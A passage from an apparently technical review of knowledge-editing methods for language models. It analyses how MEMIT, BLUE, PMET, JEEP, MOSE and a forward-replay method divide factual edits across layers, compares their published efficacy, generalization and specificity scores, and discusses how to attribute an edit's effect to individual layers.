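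| | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with movement at layer 8 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| The same as an angle | 70° | 66° | 57° | 44° | 0° |
| Remaining gap, ideal equal fifths | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Remaining gap, even spreading | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Remaining gap, no division | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
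| Remaining gap, only layer 8 edited | – | – | – | – | 0.55 |

Under even spreading, layers 4 and 5 together closed 9% of the gap instead of 40%. Layer 8 closed 33%, slightly more than the other four layers combined. The cosine at layer 8 is 1.00 by definition, because the team measured the change at that layer.

Moving the edit from layer 8 to layer 7 turns the arriving change by 44°, and moving it further back to layers 6, 5 and 4 adds 13°, 9° and 4°. Most of the 70° total therefore comes from the first step. The change from layer 4 is still far from random, because its cosine with the change from layer 8 is about 0.34. Hidden states in this model have 4,096 entries, and two unrelated vectors of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

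The responses of the later modules must be large to produce such angles. If d + Bd makes an angle of 70° with d, then Bd is at least sin 70° = 0.94 times as long as d. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* treats the Jacobian from its edited layer to the end of the model as roughly the identity, on the grounds that the residual stream dominates from the middle layers onwards. This approximation may be reasonable for the paper's edits around layer 20, but it is poor between layers 4 and 8.

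### How far a misdirected change can go

Take the gap vector just before an edit and call its length 1. A change arrives with length a and cosine c. By the law of cosines,

(remaining gap)² = 1 − 2ac + a²

The right-hand side is smallest when a = c, which leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the original gap. At layer 4, where c is 0.34, that fraction is 0.94, so a change at this angle can close at most about 6% of the gap, whatever its length. If a exceeds 2c = 0.68, the edit ends further from the target vector than it started. At layer 7, where c is 0.72, the smallest possible fraction is 0.69, and the edit ends further away only if the change is more than 1.44 times as long as the original gap.

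This explains the odd figure of 1.19 in the experiment without division. Solving the equation for a shows that the change from layer 4 arrived with a length of about 1.07, well above the limit of 0.68. Liu and colleagues warn that a step in an uncertain direction has to be small, and add that the length on arrival is hard to control because the editor chooses only the length at the start. However, the editor could measure the length on arrival by inserting a trial change during a run, then rescale the change before altering any weights.

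The shares are also too short, even taking their directions as given. With the same cosines but the best length at every layer, the remaining gap would be 0.94, 0.86, 0.72 and 0.50 after layers 4 to 7. Spreading the edit evenly left 0.96, 0.91, 0.83 and 0.69, so the shortfall accumulates. This is probably why the version without division finished closer to the target vector, at 0.23 against 0.36, despite its bad start.

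However, a layer's cosine is not fixed. In the version without division, layer 5 reduced the gap from 1.19 to 0.90, or 0.76 times its previous size. By the formula, this requires a cosine of at least 0.65, but layer 5's measured cosine under even spreading was 0.41. A likely explanation is that after layer 4 overshot, the gap vector contained much of what layer 4 had wrongly added, and layer 5 could remove some of it.

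### Three causes of loss

A layer's share can fail to close its part of the gap because it points in the wrong direction when it arrives, because it has the wrong size for that direction, or because the weight update stores only a fraction of it. The simulated edits of Li and colleagues insert the whole share, so they avoid the last problem, but all three problems contribute to the remaining gaps that Liu and colleagues measured.

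Layer 8 shows the storage loss by itself, because no later module can redirect the change before it arrives. When the team edited only this layer, the update supplied 45% of the requested change, leaving 55% of the gap. When layer 8 was the last of five edited layers, its update reduced the gap from 0.69 to 0.36, or by 48%. The preservation term in MEMIT's formula causes this shortfall.

The table below estimates how much the storage loss and the wrong directions each contribute, assuming that a change keeps its length on the way to layer 8. The second row repeats the made-up example in which half of each share arrives, and the next two rows use the measured cosines. The estimates are rough because the calculation treats 2,000 facts as one average fact.

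| Remaining gap after | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole share, right direction | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Half the share, right direction | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Whole share, measured direction | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Half the share, measured direction | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Measured by Liu and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

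The two losses together reproduce the measurements to within 0.03 at every layer, but neither does so alone. The agreement at layer 8 is partly built in, because the figure of one half came from that layer. The first four columns are a better test, and they also show that the direction loss is larger than the storage loss at every layer before the last. Only the direction loss depends on how far the change has to travel. The storage loss occurs wherever an edit is made, and early shares are small because of the divisor.

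*MetaKE* derives the same stored fraction for a single edit as s/(1 + s), where s measures how far the key stands out from the keys that the update has to protect. In a long sequence of edits, the earlier edits' keys join the protected ones, which can only lower s for later edits. *MetaKE* reports s for 500 facts, and the 95th percentile was 48.9 times the 5th on zsRE and 4 to 5 times on CounterFact. If s ran from 0.1 to 4.9, for example, the update would store 9% of the share for the fact with the lowest s and 83% for the fact with the highest. Asking every layer for twice as much would be too little for the first fact and too much for the second.

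The MetaKE paper also measured the stored fraction directly in GPT-2 XL, by editing 500 zsRE facts and projecting the change each update produced onto the requested change. MEMIT lost a large part of the requested change, especially for facts with low s. AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT that confines the weight change to directions that protected keys do not use, lost less but still fell clearly short. The MetaKE method raised the stored fraction by using feedback from a trial update to adjust each fact's target vector in advance.

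In a batch, the updates also interfere with one another. The single fraction becomes a matrix, T = M(I + M)⁻¹ with M = K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹K₁, where C₀ includes the keys of any earlier edits. The edits then produce the changes RT instead of R. Unless the keys of different facts are unrelated under this measure, T has nonzero entries off its diagonal, so the change for Michael Jordan contains a little of the change meant for Percy Snow. This second source of wrong directions does not depend on distance. Liu and colleagues used a batch of 2,000, so some of the loss they measured may come from it.

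A separate calculation in *MetaKE* supports the finding that the last edited layer produces most of the effect. For 100 zsRE edits to GPT-2 XL, the paper calculated how a slight adjustment to the target vector would affect the edited model's loss, and split the effect by the layer through which it passed. Together, the earlier edited layers accounted for a median of 0.23 times as much of the effect as the last one. But the last layer also receives the largest part of the remaining gap, so this result again doesn't separate the effect of a share's size from the effect of distance.

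### Can a different size repair a wrong direction?

The geometry suggests not, and the work on cross-lingual editing provides a test of sorts. It asks why an edit made in English often fails to change the answer in Hindi or Chinese. The researchers compared the change that an English edit requires, r₁, with the change that the same edit requires in the other language, r₂. They split r₂ into a part along r₁ and a part at right angles to it:

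r₂ = γr₁ + r₂⊥

If a fraction α of the English change reaches the other language, the squared gap, relative to the length of r₁, is

(γ − α)² + ‖r₂⊥‖²/‖r₁‖²

A better α would remove the first term, which is an error of size, but no α can affect the second, which is an error of direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, edited at layer 20 with ROME, the sideways part was between 0.88 and 0.97 times as long as r₁ for German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. Choosing the best of seven layers separately for each of 82 facts still left a sideways part 0.77 to 0.80 times as long as r₁.

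They also retrained the model so that equivalent facts had more similar internal representations across languages. For German, α rose from 0.21 to 0.86, but the sideways part barely shrank, from 0.91 to 0.86, and efficacy fell from 72.6% to 61.2%. Efficacy rose for Urdu and Chinese and hardly changed for Hindi. So letting much more of a change through did not reliably make it work. This is only indirect evidence about spreading, because the retraining also altered other things and the experiment compared languages rather than layers.

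### What the weight-error bound shows

Li and colleagues approach the problem from the weights. The error in a layer's weight change is ‖(R* − R/n) Q‖, the difference between what the directly computed changes R* and the shares R/n produce through the same key-dependent matrix Q. Adding and subtracting R, and then applying the triangle inequality, gives their bound:

error ≤ (‖R* − R‖ + ((n − 1)/n) ‖R‖) ‖Q‖

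Both terms in the bracket increase with distance from layer 8, but this raises only the upper bound on the error, not necessarily the error itself. If the directly computed change at layer 4 were exactly one fifth of the gap vector, the share would be perfect and the error zero. The bound would still be 1.6‖R‖‖Q‖, because its two terms measure the same difference in opposite directions and the bound adds them instead of letting them cancel. The looser version in the team's theorem would give 4.8‖R‖‖Q‖.

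A lower bound would settle the matter if it grew too. The team considered a lower bound equal to Q's smallest singular value multiplied by ‖R* − R/n‖. The smallest singular value measures how much Q can shrink a vector. It may be zero or close to zero, and then the lower bound rules out little or nothing. The team defends the upper bound as a description of the worst case.

Their experimental check of the theorem does not address distance. They made batches of 500 to 10,000 edits and found that their two-layer method's advantage in editing scores over the original methods mostly grew with batch size. They inferred the error in the weights from these scores. They could easily have tested it directly by computing the two weight changes at every layer and subtracting one from the other, since they already had the quantities needed. But even a large difference would not show that the share is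 wrong, because directly computed changes are not unique. The bound also does not contain the Jacobian, so we cannot use it to work out what happens to a share on its way to layer 8.

### Replaying the edit forward

If the later layers turn a change, one remedy is to let them turn the target as well. Liu and colleagues propose a method that does this in three steps:

1. Search for a target vector at the first edited layer instead of the last. For Llama 3 8B, this means finding the hidden state of "Jordan" after layer 4 that makes "baseball" most probable.
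2. Place this vector at layer 4 of the unedited model and run the model forward. Record the hidden state of "Jordan" after layers 5, 6, 7 and 8. These become the targets for the later layers.
3. Edit the layers in order, each towards its own target.

The method needs one search per fact, as MEMIT does, plus a forward run through four layers, which takes very little compute. Its targets are sure to be compatible with one another because they all come from a single run, whereas separate searches do not guarantee compatible targets.

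Later layers may turn the change made at an earlier layer, but this does not reduce its effect here. Suppose that layer 4 should change by d but its update stores only a fraction f of this. To first order, the change that arrives at layer 8 is fJd, where J is the Jacobian from layer 4 to layer 8. The target at layer 8 differs from the original hidden state by Jd, because the replay sent d through the same layers. Layer 4 therefore closes a fraction f of the gap at layer 8, whatever angle J turns the change through. Regularisation still leaves part of the gap open, and each later layer's update reduces what remains.

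The remaining gap at layer 8 fell to 0.37 after the edit at layer 4, then to 0.15, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03. Layer 4 alone closed 63% of the gap, compared with 4% under even spreading. Part of that difference is because MEMIT divides the gap vector by five at layer 4. But without the division, MEMIT's edit at that layer increased the gap to 1.19, so the better direction also matters. The two sets of fractions refer to different target vectors with different starting gaps, so 0.03 need not be a twelfth of 0.36 in absolute length.

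The argument that the targets are exactly right depends on the hidden states of the other tokens. In the replay, attention in layers 5 to 8 carries the altered "Jordan" state to the tokens after it, so their hidden states change too. The target recorded at layer 8 is sure to produce "baseball" only in combination with those changed states. If the edit at layer 4 falls short, the tokens in "plays the sport of" receive information from a partly changed "Jordan", and correcting "Jordan" at layer 8 does not undo that. Closing the gap late is therefore not equivalent to closing it early, though the difference may matter little because 63% of the change is in place from layer 4 onwards.

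The forward method also doesn't divide the edit evenly among layers. Layer 4 closes most of the gap, and the last three layers together close 12% of it. Liu and colleagues list this concentration as a limitation and consider finding a principled way to divide an edit among layers an open problem.

### A shorter gap and a more probable answer

The remaining gap measures distance from one particular vector, and the model's answer does not depend on that distance alone. For a small gap g, the log-probability of "baseball" falls short of its value at the target vector by approximately

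vᵀg

where v is the direction in which the log-probability rises fastest. Only the part of g along v counts. A long gap at right angles to v costs almost nothing, while a short one along v can cost a good deal. A change that goes past the target vector increases the gap and may make "baseball" even more probable.

*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* measures, for each fact, how much more an edit in the second language raises the log-probability of the answer in that language than an English edit does. The rank correlation between this penalty and the length of the gap between the two required changes was between 0.11 and 0.22, depending on the language, where 1 would mean that longer gaps always went with larger penalties. The paper also proves, to first order, that a small enough gap guarantees a small penalty, but that a large gap doesn't guarantee a penalty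 of any particular size.

The forward method shortened the gap and also raised efficacy and generalization. In other comparisons, a shorter gap might not come with these improvements. The version of MEMIT without division ended with a shorter gap than even spreading, but its first edit pushed the hidden state at layer 8 away from the target vector. Only measuring the target answer's probability after each layer would show whether that edit had made "baseball" less likely.

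## Does an edit work better when it is spread over more layers?

Editing five layers usually works much better than editing only the last one, especially when a batch contains thousands of facts. But editing two layers, each with its own target, often works better than spreading the edit evenly over five. The comparisons are hard to interpret because they change other things along with the number of layers.

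### One layer or several

Liu and colleagues compared four methods of making 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch. The simplest changed only the last edited layer. MEMIT spread the edit evenly over all the edited layers (five in Llama 3 8B and six in GPT-J). BLUE, which Li and colleagues proposed, changed only the first and last of these layers. The forward method changed all the edited layers, using targets from a replay.

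| Method | Llama 3: efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | GPT-J: efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 59.7 | 21.0 | 80.5 | 85.4 | 41.0 | 73.4 |
| MEMIT | 94.3 | 48.0 | 77.5 | 99.2 | 61.9 | 75.0 |
| BLUE | 96.9 | 60.1 | 81.0 | 99.1 | 69.2 | 78.0 |
| Forward method | 99.8 | 61.0 | 82.7 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 78.4 |

All figures are percentages. An edit counts towards efficacy or generalization here only if the model writes the target answer. Specificity measures how often the model's most probable output on unrelated prompts stays the same after editing.

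On Llama 3, spreading the edit over five layers instead of one raised efficacy by 35 percentage points and generalization by 27. On GPT-2 XL, efficacy rose from 43.3% to 79.7%. GPT-J had less room to improve, because editing one layer already gave 85.4% efficacy.

Spreading the edit had a mixed effect on specificity. Meng and colleagues spread it hoping to disturb the model less, but MEMIT had lower specificity than the one-layer edit on GPT-2 XL (63.5% against 68.8%) and on Llama 3. It had slightly higher specificity on GPT-J, and also on Llama 3 when the facts came from zsRE (45.3% against 43.3%). These comparisons are biased in favor of the one-layer edit, because an edit that often fails to change the answer also tends to leave other answers unchanged. Comparing specificity at equal efficacy would be more informative.

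The one-layer edit and MEMIT use the same formula and search for the target vector at the same layer, but MEMIT updates the weights five times and the one-layer edit only once. A fairer comparison would update layer 8 repeatedly. Changing this layer's output matrix does not change the key that enters it, so each pass would close the same fraction of the remaining gap. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, one pass left 0.55 of the gap. If we treat the whole batch as one average fact, two passes would leave 0.55² = 0.30, less than the 0.36 that MEMIT left after five layers, and three would leave 0.17. Facts with keys that barely stand out from the protected ones would need more passes, and each pass could do further damage to unrelated facts.

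Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, repeated MEMIT on its usual layers. They made 1,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, then reran the whole procedure on the edited model, including the search for target vectors. After four rounds, efficacy had risen from 79.0% to 99.7% and generalization from 22.0% to 35.7%, while specificity had fallen from 75.0% to 68.7%. The target vectors improved little between rounds, so most of the gain came from the extra weight updates. Edits can therefore improve substantially without additional layers. On Llama 2 7B, however, a second round of MEMIT wrecked the model, and efficacy fell from 91.7% to 14.3%.

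### The number of facts matters

Gupta and colleagues tested the update formulas with and without spreading. They first edited 1,000 CounterFact facts one at a time, and spreading made almost no difference. With MEMIT's formula on GPT-2 XL, generalization was 97.9% when they edited only layer 17 and 97.6% when they spread the edit over layers 13 to 17. Specificity was 75.2% and 76.1%, respectively.

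Spreading the edit made more difference on Llama 2 7B, where generalization rose from 91.7% to 98.0% and specificity fell from 82.8% to 77.8%. ROME's formula gave a smaller change in the same directions. But the single-layer edit was at layer 5 and the spread edit covered layers 4 to 8, so spreading the edit also moved the search for the target vector from layer 5 to layer 8. The GPT-J comparison has the same problem, and only the GPT-2 XL comparison kept the same last layer.

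Single-layer MEMIT worked well for up to 1,024 simultaneous edits on GPT-2 XL, 256 on Llama 2 and 4,096 on GPT-J. With larger batches, spreading the edit over more layers improved the results on both GPT models but not on Llama 2.

This kind of limit is expected because a key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, so at most 6,400 keys can be linearly independent. One weight matrix therefore can't generally map 10,000 keys to exactly the intended values, even if it has no old associations to preserve. Another layer has its own matrix and different keys. In practice, the limit comes earlier because the keys of different facts overlap and the update must also preserve existing knowledge.

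Gupta and colleagues also built EMMET, which extends ROME's exact-fit formula to batches of edits. It performed almost the same as MEMIT's formula, both on one layer and on several, so the advantage of spreading large batches over several layers is unlikely to depend on MEMIT's formula.

### BLUE: two layers with separate targets

BLUE stands for Boundary Layer Update. In Llama 3 it edits only layers 4 and 8, each with its own directly computed change.

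Li and colleagues chose to edit two layers after an experiment in which they edited all the usual layers in order, computing the change at each layer directly. The search at each layer stopped when its loss fell below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the target answer. The table shows the average number of steps in the search.

| Position among the edited layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
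|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 25.0 | 11.1 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-J | 10.5 | 1.7 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 16.4 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 0.32 | 0.10 | – |

After edits at two layers, the model usually already gave the target answer with high probability, so the search at the third layer could add little. The team concluded that two layers are enough.

This is good evidence that five full-sized changes are unnecessary, but averages can hide facts that remain difficult. An average of 0.63 steps could mean that 2.5% of the facts needed 25 steps each and the rest needed none. The average of exactly 25.0 at layer 4 is also suspicious, because 25 is a common limit on the search and many searches may have stopped there before reaching the required loss. The loss is measured only on the edited prompt, so it does not show whether a third layer would help with paraphrases.

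The step counts are also for layers 4 and 5, whereas BLUE edits layers 4 and 8. The team chose layer 4 because even spreading works worst there, and layer 8 because existing methods already compute their target there. They compared choices of layers on Llama 3, making 30 successive batches of 100 edits. Layers 4 and 8 gave the best results for all four editing methods the team combined with BLUE. This supports the choice for Llama 3, though the best pair could differ in other models.

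The main experiments compared BLUE with the original methods on 2,000 edits made in successive batches of 100 and on 10,000 edits made in one batch. The table gives the results for MEMIT on CounterFact, before and after adding BLUE.

| Setting | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive batches, Llama 3 | 65.7 → 99.6 | 64.7 → 94.1 | 51.6 → 83.8 |
| Successive batches, GPT-J | 98.6 → 99.7 | 95.5 → 96.9 | 63.6 → 74.6 |
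| One batch of 10,000, Llama 3 | 93.5 → 99.3 | 74.1 → 93.8 | 84.2 → 79.3 |
| One batch of 10,000, GPT-J | 98.7 → 99.6 | 87.1 → 97.4 | 74.1 → 64.9 |

When edits were made in successive batches, BLUE improved all three scores. After 3,000 successive edits to Llama 3, MEMIT alone had destroyed nearly all of the model's performance on six general language tasks, while MEMIT with BLUE preserved it well. Damage may accumulate more slowly with BLUE because it alters two weight matrices per batch instead of five.

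The paper reports an average improvement of 35.59% across four editing methods and three models. Much of this comes from MEMIT and PRUNE on Llama 3, where both had performed very badly and improved by 130% and 145% respectively. The other ten combinations of method and model improved by 15% on average, and AlphaEdit, the strongest of the original methods, improved by between 0.03% and 4%. The paper took the original methods' scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning them, so some of the difference could come from the set-up. On Llama 2 13B, adding BLUE to MEMIT raised efficacy only from 79.2% to 79.6% and slightly lowered specificity.

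In one batch of 10,000 edits, BLUE made the edits stronger but did more damage to unrelated facts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the model, since the harmonic mean of the three scores rises from 83.2 to 90.0 on Llama 3 but falls from 85.5 to 84.0 on GPT-J. BLUE may simply make a larger change, which would explain this trade-off. MEMIT's target at layer 4 is a fifth of the gap vector, while BLUE's is a whole directly computed change.

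Liu and colleagues, however, found that BLUE had higher specificity than MEMIT in a single batch. They made 2,000 edits instead of 10,000. They also measured specificity by whether the model's own predictions had changed, while the usual CounterFact score is based on whether the correct answer is still more probable than the false one. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

The two teams also disagree about how fast BLUE is. Liu and colleagues write that it doubles the computation needed to find targets, since it needs two searches per fact. Li and colleagues timed 300 single edits and found that BLUE was faster than the original methods in nearly every case. Both can be right, because updating two weight matrices instead of five saves a lot of the total time when facts are edited one at a time. The searches take most of the time when editing 10,000 facts, so a second search per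 fact matters more.

### Keeping all the layers but changing the targets

The forward method edits the same five layers as MEMIT, so its advantage cannot come from the number of layers edited. On Llama 3, it raised efficacy from 94.3% to 99.8%, generalization from 48.0% to 61.0% and specificity from 77.5% to 82.7%. With zsRE facts, specificity rose from 45.3% to 75.6%. Adding forward targets to AlphaEdit raised its CounterFact efficacy on Llama 3 from 89.0% to 99.2% and its generalization from 44.4% to 59.1%.

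MEMIT, which spreads an edit evenly over five layers, does worse than BLUE because of the vectors it gives the early layers. The number of layers is not the problem, since the forward method does well with five. The results do not show whether the length or the direction of the vectors matters more, because the forward method changes both.

Liu and colleagues object that BLUE wastes the capacity of the layers it skips. The evidence for this is weak. On Llama 3, the forward method generalized only 0.9 points better than BLUE, and on GPT-J it generalized 3.5 points worse. Its clearest advantage was on GPT-2 XL, where it scored 60.2% on generalization and BLUE scored 47.2%. The forward method also computes its targets differently, so even this gap may not be due to the three additional layers.

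The same team suggests that making most of the change in an early layer helps preserve unrelated facts. BLUE and the forward method both do this. On Llama 3, both had better specificity than editing layer 8 alone, even though they changed more layers. If the suggestion is right, specificity depends on which layers are edited as well as how many.

### Other ways of dividing the edit

Under PMET's square-root rule, if every share arrives intact and the algorithm remeasures the gap after each layer, the five layers close 0.45, 0.28, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.03 of the original gap, instead of 0.20 each. The total is the same, but the squared shares add up to 0.31 instead of 0.20, so the weights would change more if the layers were otherwise alike.

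*PMET* (2023) tested even spreading in place of this square-root rule and kept the rest of the method the same. Efficacy and generalization became much worse, while specificity and fluency improved. Square-root spreading changed the model more and caused more side effects. Both versions edited the same layers, so this is direct evidence that the size of each layer's share matters when the number of layers is fixed.

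Adding BLUE to PMET had the opposite effect from adding it to MEMIT. When Li and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in one batch, adding BLUE to PMET lowered efficacy from 97.0% to 93.6% and generalization from 86.2% to 81.5%, but raised specificity from 77.7% to 84.6%. On GPT-2 XL, it lowered efficacy from 81.1% to 67.1%. Editing two layers therefore does not always work better than editing five, even when the changes to both layers are computed directly. With successive batches of edits on Llama 3, BLUE appears to improve PMET, but the CounterFact scores reported for PMET with BLUE match those for MEMIT with BLUE to the second decimal in every column. One of these rows may be a copying error.

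Another approach is to edit two separate groups of layers. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, introduced JEEP, which edits layers 5 to 10 and 22 to 24 of LLaMA 7B. In the low layers it changes the hidden state of the subject's last token, and in the high layers that of the prompt's last token, where the model produces its answer. A single search adjusts both changes together. The team tested different versions with 10,000 CounterFact edits:

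| Version | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low layers only | 98.4 | 80.6 | 76.3 |
| High layers only | 89.8 | 56.6 | 60.7 |
| Both groups, separate searches | 98.2 | 83.3 | 72.5 |
| Both groups, joint search, even spreading | 98.8 | 84.0 | 76.3 |
| Both groups, joint search, square-root spreading in low layers | 99.8 | 85.4 | 75.7 |

With even spreading, adding the three high layers improved generalization by 3.4 points without lowering specificity. But the version that edits only the low layers has exactly the same scores as MEMIT in the paper's main comparison, so it probably is MEMIT. MEMIT gave old associations a weight of 4,000 in that comparison, while JEEP used 2,500 in the low layers. The lower weight protects old associations less, which alone could have made the edits generalize better.

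The version with separate searches is relevant to BLUE. Liu and colleagues worry that separately computed targets may not be compatible, and in this version nine layers with separate targets scored lower overall than the low layers alone. The team finished editing the low layers before searching for the high-layer change, so even a search that starts from the already edited model may not solve the problem. However, JEEP's two groups of layers act on different tokens and lie far apart, so layers 4 and 8 may interfere less.

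Methods can also choose different layers for different facts. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced MOSE in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*. For each fact, MOSE picks the layer that responds strongly to it and needs a relatively small change, then edits that layer and its two neighbours. In tests that edited Llama 3 in successive batches, editing a fixed layer gave the worst results, editing a chosen layer did better, and editing the chosen layer with its neighbours did best. They infer that knowledge is spread across layers.

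MOSE's updates give another reason why three layers might beat one. MEMIT adds a matrix to the weights, whereas MOSE multiplies them by an orthogonal matrix Q, which preserves lengths:

‖QWk‖ = ‖Wk‖

A MOSE edit can therefore rotate a module's output but cannot change its length. If the target output has a different length, no choice of Q in a single layer can produce it exactly. Editing the neighbouring layers as well provides more outputs to rotate. The benefit of editing three layers may therefore come partly from this restriction, which MEMIT does not have.

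### What a clean test would hold fixed

None of these comparisons changes only the number of layers.

| Comparison | Number of edited layers | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer or MEMIT (Liu and colleagues) | 1 or 5–6 | layer positions, number of updates, total size of the change |
| One layer or several, GPT-2 XL (Gupta and colleagues) | 1 or 5 | the same three things |
| One layer or several, GPT-J and Llama 2 (Gupta and colleagues) | 1 or 5–6 | also the layer where the search computes the target vector |
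| MEMIT or BLUE | 5–6 or 2 | positions, way of computing targets, total size |
| Low layers or JEEP | 6 or 9 | positions, edited tokens, way of computing targets, total size |
| Chosen layer or MOSE | 1 or 3 | positions, number of updates, probably total size |
| MEMIT or forward method | same | way of computing targets, total size |
| Even or square-root spreading | same | size of the shares |
| One round or several (Baghel and colleagues) | same | number of updates, new target vectors, total size |

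The comparison between the last layer and MEMIT and the GPT-2 XL comparison by Gupta and colleagues come closest to answering this question, because each keeps the last edited layer and the method for computing the target vector fixed.

A clean test would use the same model, facts, batch size, update formula and target vectors throughout. It would also have to deal with the other three differences:

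- **Position.** Layers 7 and 8 may make a better or worse pair than layers 4 and 8. The test should try several sets of each size, so that a difference between two and five layers does not depend on one lucky pair.
- **Number of updates.** One pass over five layers should compete with five passes over one layer. If both do equally well, the edit needed more updates, not more layers.
- **Total size.** Adding layers usually closes more of the gap, which by itself tends to make an edit more effective. The experimenter should adjust λ, the weight on old associations, separately for each set of layers until all of them reach the same efficacy, then compare generalization and specificity.

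Adjusting λ separately for each method is important because a shared value can favour one of them. When Gupta and colleagues varied λ, MEMIT and EMMET reached the same best overall score, but EMMET needed a higher value. Even with separate adjustment, two edits can move the hidden state at layer 8 equally far while changing the weights by different amounts, so the experimenter should report both measurements.

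Part of this test takes little extra work with the forward method, because the method's targets do not depend on how many layers come later. Stopping after layer 5 gives exactly the edit that a two-layer version would make. The remaining gaps that Liu and colleagues measured after each layer therefore also show how close edits of one, two, three, four and five layers come to the same targets. Measuring efficacy, generalization and specificity at each of these five stopping points would show whether the later layers still improve the model's answers or only bring the hidden state closer to its target.

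## Do the contributions of separate layers add up?

If an edit to layers 4 to 8 raises the probability of "baseball" by 0.99, we can divide that rise among the layers only if their effects add up, and often they don't. In the illustration of Li and colleagues' contribution scores, the scores of the five shares add up to 1.74, though no edit can raise a probability by more than 1. One reason is that the shares themselves add up to more than the whole gap vector. But even when the layers' updates add up to exactly the whole edit, their separate scores may not add up to its effect.

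### Alone, removed or averaged

Let N be the set of edited layers, and let v(S) be the rise in the target answer's probability when only the layers in the set S keep their weight changes. The full edit has the effect v(N), and the empty set has no effect. There are three common ways to credit layer i:

- **Alone:** v({i}), the effect of applying the layer's change to the unedited model. The contribution score is a measure of this kind, with simulated edits in place of weight changes.
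- **Removed:** v(N) − v(N without i), the effect that disappears when every layer except i keeps its change.
- **Shapley value:** the average of what layer i adds, taken over all the sets of other layers it could join.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. In the form given in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of vision-language models, it is

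φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain layer i, |S| is the number of layers in S, and n is the number of edited layers. Equivalently, one can apply the changes one by one, record how much layer i adds, and average this over all possible orders. With five layers, the "alone" and "removed" scores each get a weight of 1/5. The remaining 3/5 of the weight goes to the effects of adding layer i to one, two or three other layers.

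Shapley values always sum to v(N), but the other two measures may not. Two layers that have the same effect in every set get the same value, and a layer that never changes anything gets zero.

The drawback is that the number of sets doubles with every layer, so a 32-layer model has about 4.3 billion. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) and *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) apply Shapley values to all the layers of a model, and the second paper calls an exact calculation infeasible. But an edit to five layers has only 32 sets, so researchers could easily compute exact Shapley values for MEMIT.

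### Five equal updates

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that the log-odds of "baseball" start at −5 and that each of five updates adds exactly 2.

| Updates applied | Log-odds | Probability | Rise from the latest update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.007 | – |
| 1 | −3 | 0.047 | 0.04 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.22 |
| 3 | +1 | 0.731 | 0.46 |
| 4 | +3 | 0.953 | 0.22 |
| 5 | +5 | 0.993 | 0.04 |

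Applying one layer's update alone raises the probability by 0.04, and removing one from the full edit lowers it by 0.04. By either measure, the five layers together seem to account for only 0.20 of the total rise of 0.99. Each layer's Shapley value is about 0.20, because the updates are identical and their Shapley values must sum to the total rise.

Crediting the layers in the order in which MEMIT edits them gives the scores in the last column. These scores also sum to 0.99, but the third layer gets eleven times as much credit as the first for doing exactly the same thing.

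In log-odds, every one of these methods gives 2 per layer. The layers in this example do not cooperate or interfere at all, so the discrepancies come entirely from the S-shaped relation between log-odds and probability. The strength of the edit then determines which measure looks larger:

| Each update adds | Final log-odds | One alone | Removing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 2 | +5 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
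| 3 | +10 | 0.11 | 0.001 |

Someone who saw only the probabilities might wrongly conclude that the layers of the weakest edit depend on one another and that those of the strongest edit are redundant. Before interpreting a difference between the "alone" and "removed" scores, one should check whether it persists in log-odds.

### Layers that need or replace one another

Some components do interact. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two simple cases, named after logic gates. In an AND gate, the output appears only if both components work, so neither is sufficient and both are necessary. In an OR gate, either component is sufficient and neither is necessary. For two layers with a total effect of 1, the measures give:

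| Relation between the layers | One alone | Removing one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value is the same in all three rows. It divides the total fairly but doesn't show the interaction, so it should only supplement the other two measures.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for all three relations in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about John, Mary and the book. They classified connections between components by whether disrupting or restoring them changed the output, then removed one or two connections into the same component. In AND gates, removing a second connection made little further difference. In OR gates, removing one had little effect. In additive gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The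 results for pairs are more informative because the classification already relied on single interventions. They also found that OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while AND gates usually joined components with different functions.

MEMIT's five updates all push the same token's hidden state towards the same target vector. By analogy with these results, one might expect the updates to add up or substitute for one another, but not to depend on one another.

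### Saved changes or a new edit?

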